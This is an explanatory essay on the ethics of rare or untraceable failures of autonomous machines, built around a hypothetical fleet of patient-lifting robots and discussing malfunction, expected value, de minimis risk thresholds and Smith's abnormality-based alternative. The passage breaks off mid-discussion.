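# Whether improbable or undetected failures of autonomous machines matter morally

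## What a remote or undetected malfunction is

Machines that act without a person steering each movement sometimes fail in ways so improbable that a manufacturer may see no reason to plan for them. Some failures leave no evidence that anyone would trace to a machine. Philosophers disagree about whether such failures place moral obligations on the people who build and use the machines, and about whether anyone is answerable for the harm. Some of the disagreement arises because words such as "risk", "responsible" and "undetected" each have several meanings.

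### The lifting-robot case

Suppose hospitals and care homes use 5 million robots to lift frail patients out of beds and chairs. Each robot works around one patient for 2,000 hours a year, and in any given hour it has a one in ten billion chance of failing in a way that kills the patient. Such a failure is remote, meaning that its probability is very low. The fleet is hypothetical, and the figures were chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

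Each patient's risk over a year is 2,000 ÷ 10,000,000,000, which is 0.0000002, or one in 5 million. Across 5 million patients, the fleet kills an average of one patient a year. If the failures are independent, the chance of a year with no deaths is (1 − 0.0000002) raised to the power 5,000,000, which is about e⁻¹, or 37%. The chance of at least one death in a year is therefore about 63%.

| | One patient | The whole fleet |
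|---|---|---|
| Hours of use in a year | 2,000 | 10 billion |
| Expected deaths in a year | 0.0000002 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one death in a year | 1 in 5 million | 63% |
| Chance of at least one death in ten years | 1 in 500,000 | over 99.99% |

Now suppose that half of the deaths would pass for the ordinary deaths of frail people. For example, a patient's heart stops an hour after a robot lifts them, the doctor had been half expecting it, and nobody examines the robot. People then trace an average of one death every two years to a robot, and none in about 61% of years. In roughly one year out of four, the fleet kills at least one patient but nobody traces any death to a robot.

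### Autonomous systems and the ways they fail

Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, describes a case similar to the invented fleet but smaller. Lifting robots in a care home adapt their pressure and speed to each resident. One resident, Tom, expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower runs in the garden, and the combination makes the robot pull too hard and too fast, wrenching his shoulders and wrists.

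An autonomous system is a machine that selects and carries out actions without a person directing each one. Porter distinguishes three ways a machine can be independent of people: nobody intervenes in what it does, nobody watches it continuously, or nobody has spelled out the steps it follows. The lifting robots are independent in all three ways to some degree, since no one works the arms during a lift, the care worker may be in the next room, and no engineer wrote down how fast to raise this particular patient. A failure is easier to miss when the care worker is out of the room, and it is harder to foresee because the robot's exact steps were not specified in advance.

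A malfunction is behaviour that departs from what the makers designed or trained the machine to do. Harm alone does not make behaviour a malfunction. *On malfunctioning software* (Floridi, Fresco and Primiero, 2015) contrasts a car that emits pollutants with an oven that damages the kitchen floor. A petrol engine pollutes even when it runs perfectly, whereas other ovens cook without damaging floors, so only the oven malfunctions. By the same test, a lifting robot malfunctions if it crushes a rib, but not if it leaves the faint bruise that any lift would leave.

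*Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (Goodall, 2014) states that "any system ever engineered has occasionally failed" and lists causes of collisions ranging from hardware failures and software bugs to errors of perception and reasoning. Broken parts are the most familiar cause. Engineers describe the process as a chain, and *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) takes its version from ISO 26262, a safety standard for the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles. A fault is an abnormal condition that can make a component fail. It may produce an error, which is a gap between a measured value and the correct one, and the error may lead to a failure, in which the intended behaviour stops. In a lifting robot, the fault might be a worn force sensor, the error a reading that is too low, and the failure an arm that keeps squeezing.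 The wear is specific to that robot, and other robots may have perfect sensors.

Software is different in this respect. Floridi and colleagues argue that, hardware aside, no copy of a program can be less reliable than another, because any fault lies in the design that all the copies share. They cite a 2008 patch for the game *EVE Online* that used the same file name as the operating system's start-up file, after which several thousand computers would not start. On this account, what people call a software malfunction is typically a design error for which only the designer is responsible. The *failure* entry (2020) in Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, likewise states that its concept of failure "does not apply to items consisting of software only".

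De Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can't Software Malfunction?*, reject the argument. They argue that software has become too complex for any technique to locate every fault reliably, and that so many people and processes are involved in creating and running it that it can perform badly with no broken hardware and no design error. Their objection weakens the claim about who is responsible more than the claim about copies, since five million robots that run the same program on the same hardware still share any fault in that program.

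Tom's robot illustrates how a learned controller, a program that engineers train on data instead of writing out its rules, can do harm even when every part is sound and all the code runs as written. A second road-vehicle standard, ISO 21448, calls such shortcomings "functional insufficiencies". *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) explains that, under the standard, they should not be treated as equivalent to faults because they call for different measures. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), a component whose electrical failures are too harmless to receive any safety rating under ISO 26262 can still contribute to hazards from functional insufficiencies. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) points out that these hazards appear only in particular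 situations, some of them unknown when the safety analysis begins. An oddly phrased request next to a running lawnmower is one such situation.

An engineer could reasonably decline to blame Tom's injury on a fault. The robot still malfunctioned, because its makers meant it to lift people gently and it did not.

### One patient's risk and the fleet's risk

Hansson (2005), in *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*, lists four common meanings of "risk": an unwanted event, its cause, its probability, and its statistical expectation value. If a smoker has a 10% probability of getting lung cancer from smoking, people may call the cancer, the smoking, or the 10% a risk.

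A probability is a number from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain). It may come from counting how often something has happened or from an expert's estimate, and Hansson insists on distinguishing the two because people tend to be overconfident in their own estimates. In the lifting-robot case, the probability of one in ten billion is simply assumed, but a real manufacturer would have to get its figures by counting or estimating.

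An expected value is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In Hansson's example, 200 divers each run a 0.1% risk of death, so the expected number of deaths is 0.2. Expected values can also be added together. If an operation has a 1% chance of an accident that kills five people and a 2% chance of another that kills one, it carries 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.07 expected deaths. The risks to individual patients can therefore be added up across the fleet, where 5 million risks of 0.0000002 make one expected death. A complete calculation would weigh that death against the good the robots do, including preventing falls and sparing nurses back injuries.

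The individual and fleet figures describe the same facts but bear on different decisions. A patient who agrees to a year of lifts accepts a one in 5 million chance of dying from them. The manufacturer can expect its fleet to kill about one person a year, and a death in the first year is more likely than not. Quoting only one of these figures partly prejudges whether such an improbable failure matters morally.

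Expected value leaves out some differences that can matter morally, though. Suppose that a single event, such as a bad software update, would trigger the fatal fault in every robot at once, and that this event has a probability of one in 5 million a year. Each patient's risk and the expected number of deaths stay the same. But the chance that anybody dies in a given year drops from 63% to one in 5 million, and if the event happens, it kills 5 million people. Hansson gives an example with smaller numbers. A 1 in 1,000 chance that 1,000 people die has the same expected value as a 1 in 10 chance that 10 people die, but he says there can be moral reasons to regard one as more serious than the other. He adds that the calculation leaves out how risks and benefits are distributed. Most people care whether someone who stands to make a fortune from a danger faces it personally or exposes somebody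 else to it.

The lifting-robot case assumes independent failures. These can still come from a flaw in shared software, as long as the trigger is as local as Tom's lawnmower.

### Three things that "undetected" can mean

Electropedia's *latent fault* (2024) defines a latent fault as a "fault that has not become apparent" and notes that preventive maintenance or a system failure may eventually reveal it. A cracked pin in a robot's elbow is a latent fault until a technician finds it or the arm drops. Until then it has hurt no one, and the robot may be scrapped with the pin still cracked and no patient harmed.

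With an untraceable harm, someone has already suffered. Everybody on the ward knows that the patient whose heart stops an hour after the lift has died, but nobody can ever establish that the robot caused the death. Half of the deaths in the lifting-robot case are of this kind.

An undiscoverable defect is one that no available test could have revealed before the machine went into use. Because the available tests change, a manufacturer that would be excused for missing a defect now might not be excused for missing the same defect in ten years.

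These conditions often occur separately. If a technician skips an inspection, the cracked pin stays latent, but it was discoverable, because five minutes with a torch would have revealed it. A defect that no test could have caught may be obvious to everyone the first time it kills someone. And a manufacturer might know from its own statistics that its robots cause heart failure in some patients, even though no pathologist could say which of last year's deaths the robots caused.

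Being undetected also differs from being unforeseen. Porter classifies harms by whether anyone foresaw the machine's behaviour and whether anyone foresaw the resulting harm. Harms within a known and accepted error rate count as foreseen, even though nobody wants them. A manufacturer that knows the rate of one in ten billion an hour therefore foresees about one death a year, although it cannot foresee whose. In Tom's case, by contrast, nobody foresaw either what the robot did or the injury it caused. A failure can be improbable or unforeseen without being both.

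### Obligation, blame and liability

When a patient dies, people ask who is responsible. The Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI, which *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) summarises, divides that into plainer questions, including whose duty it was to do something, who is answerable, and who is liable.

Duty concerns what the manufacturer and the care home ought to do, before any failure, about a fault that will almost certainly never affect a given patient. Risk imposition means exposing another person to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs. A manufacturer can wrong its patients in this way even in a year when all of them survive. Blame concerns people's past conduct, and on most accounts it requires that they had some control over what happened and could reasonably have foreseen it. Liability concerns who must pay compensation or face a legal penalty.

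According to *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023), having caused a harm is necessary but not sufficient for both moral responsibility and legal liability, and liability arises only once an actual harm has occurred. So a manufacturer that ships untested robots and gets lucky has broken an obligation but owes no damages. A careful manufacturer whose robot causes harm through an undiscoverable defect may have to pay under strict liability, which does not depend on fault, even though nobody has grounds to blame it. A careless manufacturer whose robot causes an untraceable harm deserves blame but will never pay, because the victim's family doesn't know it has a claim.

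Goodall considers the suggestion that automated cars need no ethics because they will rarely be responsible for a crash. He replies that this confuses not being liable with behaving ethically. The opposite difficulty arises when it seems that someone should answer for a harm, but nobody meets the usual conditions of responsibility. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

### Four views

The deepest disagreement is about what obligations exist before a failure, and four views on this have serious defenders. The de minimis principle holds that a sufficiently small risk may be ignored, so a manufacturer may have nothing to weigh if the odds of failure are one in ten billion an hour. A second view measures risk by how abnormal a failure would be, meaning how much special explanation it would need (its normic risk), and holds that people may disregard failures that are abnormal enough, whatever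 their probability. A third view holds that every chance counts, so one expected death a year matters as much as one certain death a year, however thinly the risk is spread and whether or not anyone would ever notice. The fourth asks whether the manufacturer could justify the robot's risk to each patient individually, given what that patient could gain or lose from it.

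## The view that very improbable failures may be ignored

Under the de minimis principle, people may ignore a risk when making a decision if the risk is small enough. *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk* (Smith 2022) introduces the principle with the example of a cook who is missing an ingredient. The cook may ask whether driving to the shop is worth the time, or whether the shop will still be open. Few cooks ask whether the drive might kill somebody, because although they know a fatal crash is possible, the risk is so small. The name comes from the legal maxim *de minimis non curat lex*, which means that the law does not concern itself with trifles.

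Ignoring a risk differs from accepting one. *Against the De Minimis Principle* (Lundgren and Stefánsson 2020) gives the example of someone who takes a medicine despite a very high risk of side effects, because the expected benefit is large enough. That person has weighed the side effects. A manufacturer might likewise conclude that its lifting robots prevent enough falls to justify an average of one death a year. Under the de minimis principle, the manufacturer could leave those deaths out of the weighing altogether.

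### Official cut-offs

Government agencies apply the same idea with explicit numbers. Adler (2007), in *Why De Minimis?*, collects examples from the United States. Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency considers tightening its emission standards for a cancer-causing pollutant if it adds more than one in a million to the most exposed person's lifetime cancer risk. The Food and Drug Administration licenses some cancer-causing food additives only if even a heavy consumer's added risk stays within the same limit. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's goal is that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to an average neighbour's risk of sudden accidental death, or one in two million a year.

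The lifting robots would meet the nuclear goal, since each patient's risk is 1 in 5 million a year. The one-in-a-million limit covers a lifetime, and a patient would reach it after five years of lifts. An agency that used this limit would therefore disregard the risk to someone recovering from a hip operation but count the risk to someone who spends six years in a care home.

Other agencies use different thresholds. According to Adler, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration does not regulate a workplace carcinogen if the added risk over a working life is well below one in a thousand. The Army Corps of Engineers has designed many levees to withstand the "100-year flood", a level that the water has a 1% chance of exceeding in any year. The engineers do not design these levees for larger floods, though they know that larger floods happen.

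### The cost of deciding

A low probability already gives an outcome little weight in an expected-value calculation. Defenders of a probability cut-off have to explain why the outcome should sometimes have no weight at all. The most promising explanation, according to Adler, is that considering every possible outcome takes too much effort.

He begins with an imaginary official who can instantly and effortlessly assign a probability and a value to every possible history of the world. Such an official would choose the policy with the highest expected value, counting every outcome, however improbable. The official would have no reason to use a probability cut-off, even if it gave the same answer nearly every time, because the full calculation takes no effort and avoids the rare mistakes.

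Adler reaches a similar verdict on moral theories that give people rights against being killed. He imagines a chemical that kills people with a very rare mutation and has no effect on anyone else. A polluter releases it, to nobody's benefit, and a person with the mutation dies. If the right applied only to risks above the threshold, and any given person's chance of having the mutation was below it, the right would give the victim no complaint. Adler thinks defenders of rights should reject that conclusion.

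Officials have limited time and attention, and a cut-off can save them work. They can leave improbable outcomes out of an analysis, or do a quick check first and a full analysis only if somebody's risk is high enough. A robot manufacturer needs some such shortcut, because its engineers could never consider every combination of worn sensors, odd requests and garden machinery.

Adler doubts, though, that anyone can say which shortcuts are good. A good shortcut must do more than save effort, since deciding everything by coin flip would also save effort. A rule that ignored every cancer risk below 1 in 10 would be easy to apply but plainly too lax. To find out whether a shortcut's savings outweigh its mistakes, an official would have to compare the decisions it produces with those a full analysis would produce, which requires doing the full analysis. Adler concludes that some cut-offs are probably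 justified but that no accepted method identifies them. He also doubts that cut-offs make officials easier to supervise, because experts argue about whether a risk is really below one in a million, whereas anyone with a radar gun can check whether a car is doing 55 miles an hour.

In the lifting-robot case, a crude estimate shows who can use the cost of deciding as an excuse. Regulators often compare small risks of death with money using a "value of statistical life", which Adler sets at $6 million in one of his examples. At that price, the fleet's one expected death a year costs $6 million, or $1.20 for each robot, and the manufacturer can afford to study the fault. A care home with 200 robots faces 0.00004 expected deaths a year, worth $240, and a single staff meeting about the problem could cost more than that. The two sums are so far apart that a better estimate would hardly change the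 result, which is a reply to Adler if he asks what justifies the crude one. The hourly probability of failure is the same in both places, so a cut-off based only on that probability would excuse the manufacturer along with the care home.

### Where to set the threshold

Even if a threshold makes sense in principle, someone has to choose it. Lundgren and Stefánsson review the options that the philosopher Martin Peterson discussed in 2002. They leave aside for now a version that depends on whether anyone could detect the harm.

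The simplest option is to ignore any risk below a fixed probability, such as one in a million, though proposals have gone as high as one in 10,000. Peterson objects that any such number is arbitrary, because nobody can explain why a lifetime risk of 1 in a million is negligible and one of 1.00001 in a million is not. An arbitrary line can still be useful, as speed limits are, but that doesn't show that a risk just below it matters less than a risk just above it. The choice of number also makes a large practical difference. With a limit of one in a million a year for each patient, the manufacturer could ignore a fault that killed nearly five people a year across the fleet, and with a limit of one in 10,000, it could ignore one that killed nearly 500.

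A second option is to compare the risk with the natural rate of the same harm. In *Science and Its Limits*, Weinberg defends a version that he and a colleague published in 1978. He argues that natural radiation has always reached everyone and the human race has survived, so the natural dose cannot be very harmful. An additional man-made dose that is small by comparison should then be acceptable. His colleague suggested limiting the man-made dose to about 20% of the average natural dose, which is the standard deviation of the natural dose.

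Peterson replies that some natural risks, such as the risk from the radioactive gas radon, are far from negligible, and that some risks do not occur naturally at all. Both replies apply to the robots. If the harm is defined as "death in a robot's grip", its natural rate is zero, so no failure rate above zero would be low enough to ignore. If the harm is simply "death", the natural rate among frail people is high. If one patient in ten dies of other causes each year, a limit of 20% of that rate would let the robots kill one patient in fifty, which is 100,000 people a year. Weinberg's reasoning works better for radiation, because the extra exposure is physically the same kind as natural exposure, which people have long survived.

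Weinberg also suggests treating some large accidents as acts of God if experts put their probability below about one in a billion a year. Congress would still be responsible for victims' compensation above a legal maximum. The lifting robots would not qualify for this treatment, because a fatal failure happens somewhere in the fleet about once a year.

Peterson prefers a vague limit. He argues that people can agree that a lifetime risk of one in a trillion is negligible while disagreeing about one in a million, just as they can agree that someone is tall without agreeing on the height at which tallness begins. Lundgren and Stefánsson reply that even the clear cases depend on how many people bear the risk. In a population of 100 people, it may seem reasonable to ignore a risk of one in 10,000. In a population of 10²⁰, a risk of one in a trillion for each person amounts to 100 million expected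 deaths. They also object that individually negligible risks can add up to a virtually certain death, which is a problem for every kind of threshold. A vague limit also gives little guidance about the robots, because a few years of lifts bring a patient's risk close to one in a million, the figure people disagree about.

Smith is less troubled by the lack of an agreed threshold. A regulator has to publish a number, but a theory of rational choice can leave the threshold open, just as it leaves open how much somebody values a holiday. People can narrow down the threshold using decisions they are confident about. If a cook may ignore the risk of a fatal crash on the way to the shop, the threshold must be higher than the probability of that crash. This method shows which thresholds fit a person's existing judgements, but it gives no reason to reject the view that the cook ought to give the crash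 a very small weight rather than none.

### How the calculation changes

Smith also gives the principle a precise form. He starts with ordinary expected utility theory, in which "utility" is a number for how good or bad an outcome is. The expected utility of an action A is

EU(A) = Σ Pr(O | A) × u(O)

where Pr(O | A) is the probability of outcome O given the action, u(O) is the outcome's utility, and Σ means adding up the results for all the possible outcomes. Any outcome with a probability above zero can affect the total.

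Smith then picks a small probability t as the threshold and uses φ for the statement that none of the outcomes with a probability below t will happen. The de minimis expected utility is

DEU(A) = Σ Pr(O | A and φ) × u(O)

One removes every outcome with a probability below the threshold t, scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, and calculates expected utility as usual.

Suppose a patient assigns a utility of 1 to a comfortable year of robot lifts, −10 million to death, and 0 to a year without the robot. The ordinary expected utility of using the robot is 0.9999998 × 1 + 0.0000002 × (−10,000,000), which is about −1, so the patient should refuse it. If outcomes less probable than one in a million are ignored, death is left out of the calculation and the comfortable year gets a probability of 1. The expected utility is then 1, so the patient may accept the robot.

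Which outcomes the manufacturer may ignore depends on how it describes them. If it lists the possible numbers of deaths in the fleet in a year, the probability is 37% for no deaths, 37% for one and 18% for two, and first falls below the threshold of one in a million at ten. Ignoring the possibility of ten or more deaths leaves the expected number at almost exactly one. But if the manufacturer lists each patient's death as a separate outcome, each has a probability below the threshold, so it could ignore all 5 million. Smith considers this dependence on description a serious flaw, and it is one of his reasons for measuring risk by abnormality instead of probability.

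He claims only that people may ignore outcomes below the threshold, leaving open that they may also count them. A manufacturer that studies an improbable fault makes no mistake on his account.

### Threats, headaches and endless games

Smith's *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, a later reply to critics, argues that counting every possibility can lead to the wrong decision even when the counting is easy. Smith denies that saving effort is the main reason to ignore small risks. If it were the only reason, faster computers would steadily weaken the case for ignoring them.

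Smith's 2022 paper describes a stranger who demands a wallet and threatens to order a nuclear strike if he doesn't get it. He is almost certainly lying, but suppose there is a one-in-a-billion chance that he is telling the truth, and that the war would kill 5 billion people. Refusing him then carries five expected deaths. That is far worse than losing a wallet, so expected utility theory requires the victim to hand it over. If the probability is only one in a hundred billion, refusing still carries 0.05 expected deaths. Smith points out that higher stakes can make up for any reduction in probability, for example if we also count the survivors' suffering and all the people who would never be born. If we may instead ignore probabilities below some threshold, and that threshold is high enough to exclude the threat, the victim may keep the wallet.

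Philosophers call this kind of case Pascal's mugging, after a story by Nick Bostrom. As Balfour explains in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Bostrom's mugger offers a fictional version of the philosopher Blaise Pascal an astronomically large reward for his wallet. Balfour's own mugger bases his pitch on research about threats to humanity's survival. Smith also borrows a case without a mugger from Balfour. A shopper is choosing between two grocery shops, and the route to one passes diplomatic buildings. Taking that route slightly raises the chance of hitting an envoy's car, ruining urgent negotiations and setting off a nuclear war. If the shopper counts this possibility, it can easily outweigh the prices and the length of the drive.

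Smith's other argument starts from the view that no number of mild headaches is as bad as the death of one innocent person. If every headache is equally bad, expected utility theory can represent this view only by treating the death as infinitely bad. But an infinite loss multiplied by any positive probability is still infinite. Driving to the pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend carries some chance of killing a pedestrian, so the drive becomes infinitely bad and the friend must put up with the headache. Smith thinks someone might reasonably refuse to trade a life for any number of headaches and still drive to the pharmacy. Ignoring probabilities below a threshold allows both preferences.

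Some philosophers respond by giving up the conviction that a death outweighs any number of headaches. Another response is to count each additional headache for less, say 1 for the first, ½ for the second and ¼ for the third. The total then never exceeds 2, so a death that counts for 2 or more outweighs any number of headaches. Smith objects that this values people's well-being unequally, since the tenth headache hurts as much as the first.

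If a hospital treated a patient's death as infinitely bad, ordinary expected utility theory could not help it choose between a robot and a nurse who lifts by hand. Either might kill a patient, so both options would come out as infinitely bad. The hospital could ignore risks below some threshold, but this would have an odd result. It could impose a risk just below the threshold on a patient to spare a nurse a mild backache, yet no finite benefit could justify a risk just above it. The conviction about headaches gives no reason to expect such a sudden change.

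The oldest argument for ignoring small probabilities concerns a gamble that Nicolaus Bernoulli devised in 1713. The encyclopedia entry *The St. Petersburg Paradox* describes the modern version, in which a player flips a coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if this happens on the first flip, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible outcome adds $1 to the expected value (for example, ⅛ × $8), so the expected value is infinite. A player who went by expected value would pay any finite price for one game, despite having a 75% chance of winning no more than $4. The problem also affects more realistic offers, because a promise of such a game has infinite expected value if there is any positive probability that someone will honour it.

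Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714 that people should treat very small probabilities as zero. With a threshold of one in a million, every prize in the St Petersburg game from the twentieth flip onwards drops out, and the game is worth about $19. Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, revives this suggestion as "Nicolausian discounting" and applies it whatever the stakes. He argues that people who maximise expected utility will in some situations very probably, and needlessly, end up "poor and on death's door". Monton goes further than Smith, who thinks only that people may ignore such possibilities, by arguing that they should. On his view, a manufacturer that spent money to fix a fault below the threshold would be making a mistake.

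### Problems with discounting

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) argues that every way of evaluating gambles has at least one of three unattractive features. It may be reckless, letting tiny probabilities of enormous stakes outweigh anything else. It may be timid, refusing to accept a slightly lower probability of winning in exchange for a vastly bigger prize. Or it may violate transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

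They note that the same problems arise for losses. One day of severe pain for certain seems better than a 90% chance of ten days, which seems better than an 81% chance of a hundred days. The series can continue, with each step making the pain ten times as long and nine tenths as likely. After 200 steps, the probability is below one in a billion. If every step makes things worse and transitivity holds, the certain day of pain is better than this tiny chance of an unimaginably long period of pain. This is the reckless conclusion, and accepting it resembles handing over the wallet.

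A discounter avoids this conclusion by rejecting one of the steps. With a threshold of one in a million, the prospect after 131 steps is worse than any before it. After 132 steps, the pain lasts ten times as long and is only slightly less likely, but the discounter ignores it because its probability is now below the threshold. The discounter would therefore pay to exchange the first prospect for the second. This is hard to defend, although defenders of expected utility have the similar difficulty of explaining why they should hand their wallet to Pascal's mugger.

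In *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, Cibinel (2023) challenges discounters to say how they apply the threshold. In some lotteries, every outcome is improbable and intuitively none should be ignored, so discounters need a procedure for deciding which improbable outcomes to ignore. One candidate, tail discounting, arranges the outcomes from worst to best and cuts off only the improbable extremes at either end. Cibinel argues that any precise procedure either still lets tiny chances of enormous stakes dominate or produces circular preferences, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. Letting the threshold vary with the context does not help. Tail discounting would not help the robot manufacturer either. If the manufacturer ranked the possible years by number of deaths, the procedure would cut off only the very worst years and leave the average at almost exactly one death.

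*Deontological decision theory* (Barrington 2022) lists some practical effects of excluding a possibility altogether. People who do this become indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, and between a bad outcome and a much worse one with the same probability. They also refuse any bet on the excluded possibility, since they treat its probability as zero. A manufacturer that excluded the fatal fault would see no benefit in a one-cent part that made the fault a thousand times rarer. It would not care whether the fault killed one patient or everyone on the ward. Because insurance is a kind of bet, it would also refuse to insure itself against the deaths at any price.

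Another way to deal with the stranger is to put an upper limit on how good or bad anything can be, so that he gains nothing by threatening more people once the limit is reached. This has the same drawback as counting later headaches for less. *Pascal's mugging*, a wiki entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a different approach, which assumes that the chance of anybody having the power to affect 10ⁿ people is about 1 in 10ⁿ. If the stranger threatens ten times as many people, his threat becomes ten times less likely and the expected loss stays the same. He can't win just by naming a bigger number, though the expected loss could still exceed the value of the wallet. Neither approach requires ignoring small probabilities, so one can reject the stranger's demand without accepting the de minimis principle.

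Expected value faces a different problem when the stakes include the whole future. In *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, Wilkinson argues that the evidence plausibly supports a probability distribution for which the expected value of humanity's future is undefined. If so, moral views that rely on expected value alone imply that no real option is ever better than another. The lifting robots, considered on their own, don't raise this problem because they could kill only a limited number of patients.

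### Extreme cases and ordinary failures

The stranger and the coin game are reasons to doubt that expected value is the right guide to every decision, but they give the manufacturer little reason to ignore a failure with a probability of one in ten billion per hour. Smith objects that the nuclear threat takes over the whole decision, and the lifting robots' fatal fault does not. If a life is valued at $6 million, counting the fault means spending up to $1.20 per robot each year to eliminate it, and the manufacturer can still give comfort, cost and the prevention of falls their usual importance. Nobody can inflate the stakes to make up for the low probability either, because a failing robot kills only the patient it is lifting.

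How often a risk is repeated also matters. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, a forum post, argues that expected value makes sense because people face many chances. A 10% chance of a dollar is worth ten cents because ten such deals bring in a dollar on average. The post also argues that some probabilities are too low to be worth caring about. This reasoning may justify a patient in ignoring the robot's fault, since the patient would have to live for millions of years before dying from it became likely. But it counts against the manufacturer ignoring the fault, since the manufacturer can expect about one such death a year.

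Everyday precautions against small risks show the same pattern. According to a rough estimate in *Most\* small probabilities aren’t pascalian*, another forum post, crossing a road once without looking carries about an 8 in a million chance of serious injury. A person who did this daily for fifty years would have about a 14% chance of at least one serious injury, even though the risk could be called negligible each time. Nobody thinks that looking both ways means giving in to Pascal's mugger. Similarly, the cook can reasonably leave a crash out of the decision to drive to the shop, partly because the cook has already fastened a seat belt and partly because engineers and lawmakers have already thought about crashes.

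The principle is most persuasive for a patient or a small care home, because their decision covers few lifts and they can rely on the manufacturer to have studied the fault. It is less persuasive for the manufacturer, which has nobody else to rely on for that.

The bad software update that would make every robot fail at once is closer to the stranger's threat. Its probability is one in 5 million a year, which is below a threshold of one in a million, so the manufacturer would leave it out of its calculation, as would each patient. But the expected loss is no greater than with independent failures, so counting it would not dominate the manufacturer's decisions either. The manufacturer might greatly reduce the danger by sending each update to a few hundred robots first, and few people would say it should skip this precaution because the disaster is so unlikely.

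## The view that abnormal failures may be ignored

Smith wants to keep the idea that people may ignore some risks, and he proposes ignoring outcomes that would be abnormal, meaning that they would need a special explanation. He also formulates a precise probability threshold, but he does not recommend it because two problems persuade him that low probability is the wrong test. One of his examples is a car whose brakes fail, so his view is directly relevant to malfunctions.

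### Two problems with a probability threshold

Suppose a householder wants to drill into a wall to hang a painting. One in 10,000 houses of the same age and area has asbestos in its walls, and half of those contain blue asbestos and half brown, which are equally harmful. If the threshold for ignoring an outcome is 1 in 15,000, the chance of releasing asbestos dust is too high to ignore. But if the householder lists blue dust and brown dust as separate outcomes, each has a probability of 1 in 20,000, so the householder may ignore both and start drilling. Smith calls this the disjunction problem, because a disjunction (a statement of the form "A or B") can be more probable than either of its parts. The robot manufacturer faces the same problem when it lists the possible deaths from its fleet separately.

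Requiring the most detailed description available would leave no outcomes to calculate with. Smith points out that the drill could also release plaster, wood or concrete in some exact quantity, and a detailed enough list would contain millions of outcomes, all below the threshold and therefore excluded. Another possible repair is to ignore an outcome only if it is much less probable than some other outcome on the list. This always leaves at least one outcome, but if millions are about equally improbable, the rule excludes none of them and the threshold has no effect.

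The lottery problem is a moral objection to ignoring outcomes whose probability falls below a threshold. Someone draws a ticket from a barrel containing one marked ticket and many blank ones, and kills an innocent person if the ticket is marked. With enough blank tickets, the probability of a death falls below any threshold, so the person running the draw could ignore it. Smith finds this deeply objectionable, yet he would still drive to the pharmacy for his friend's painkillers, even though the drive may be more likely to kill somebody than the draw. A probability threshold cannot support both judgements. If both deaths fall below it and the draw would provide slightly cheaper painkillers, the theory even requires him to choose the draw.

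The draw may be repugnant partly because whoever runs it intends to kill if the marked ticket comes up, whereas the driver intends no harm. A robot that chose its grip at random from a long list containing one fatal grip would test the role of risk more cleanly, since its makers might not want anyone to die. It still seems wrong for them to ignore the fatal grip just because the list is long.

### Ranking outcomes by abnormality

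If a bus ride normally takes no more than 20 minutes, a longer ride needs an explanation, such as a breakdown or roadworks. A poker player who holds three of a kind and loses to a better hand is unlucky, but the loss needs no explanation. Smith uses this contrast to distinguish the ticket draw from the drive to the pharmacy. The marked ticket could come up as easily as any other, whereas a death on the drive would mean that something had gone badly wrong, perhaps brake failure or the driver losing consciousness.

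He turns the contrast into a ranking. Each possibility gets a whole number for its abnormality, written ab, with 0 for the most normal possibilities, 1 for the next most normal, and so on. The ranking follows three rules:

ab(W) = 0, where W is a statement that is true whatever happens

ab(∅) = ∞, where ∅ is a contradiction

ab(X or Y) = the lower of ab(X) and ab(Y)

The reason for the third rule is that "X or Y" can come true through either part, so explaining it takes no more than explaining the easier part. Suppose a cracked pin has an abnormality of 2 and the simultaneous failure of two separate sensors has an abnormality of 4. Then "a cracked pin or a double sensor failure" has an abnormality of 2. To find how abnormal X would be if Y were already given, one subtracts:

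ab(X | Y) = ab(X and Y) − ab(Y)

To make a decision, one picks a threshold t and excludes every outcome whose abnormality, given the action, is greater than t. If ψ is the statement that none of the excluded outcomes happens, the "normic de minimis expected utility" of an action A is

NDEU(A) = Σ Pr(O | A and ψ) × u(O)

This is the formula for a probability threshold, except that abnormality determines which outcomes to leave out. Probability still determines how much the others count. The patient deciding whether to accept a year of lifts can leave death out of the calculation if only a highly abnormal breakdown could cause it, and so may accept. If the robot instead killed by random draw with the same probability, the patient would have to count death and should refuse.

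The third rule solves the lottery problem without anyone having to judge what needs explaining. Some ticket must be drawn, so "ticket 1 or ticket 2 or ... or the last ticket" has an abnormality of 0. At least one ticket must then have an abnormality of 0, and if all the tickets are equally normal, they all do, so no threshold can exclude the marked one. In the asbestos case, the rule implies that if "blue or brown dust" is too normal to ignore, so is at least one of the colours. A more detailed description can still change a decision by separating an abnormal version of an outcome from a normal one, but Smith proves that the results stop changing once the description is detailed enough.

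He thinks abnormality and probability both reflect ways people ordinarily judge risks, and he does not claim that only abnormality is a true measure of risk.

### Broken parts in a large fleet

A cracked pin in a robot's elbow is abnormal in the same way as failed brakes. If the fleet's deaths all come from broken parts, this view may allow the manufacturer to leave them out of its decisions, and the figure of one in ten billion is irrelevant. Lundgren and Stefánsson object that an outcome can be abnormal without being rare (*Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?*, 2023). For example, a harm might depend on a medical condition that is abnormal but common, and the view would then allow people to ignore a high probability of somebody dying.

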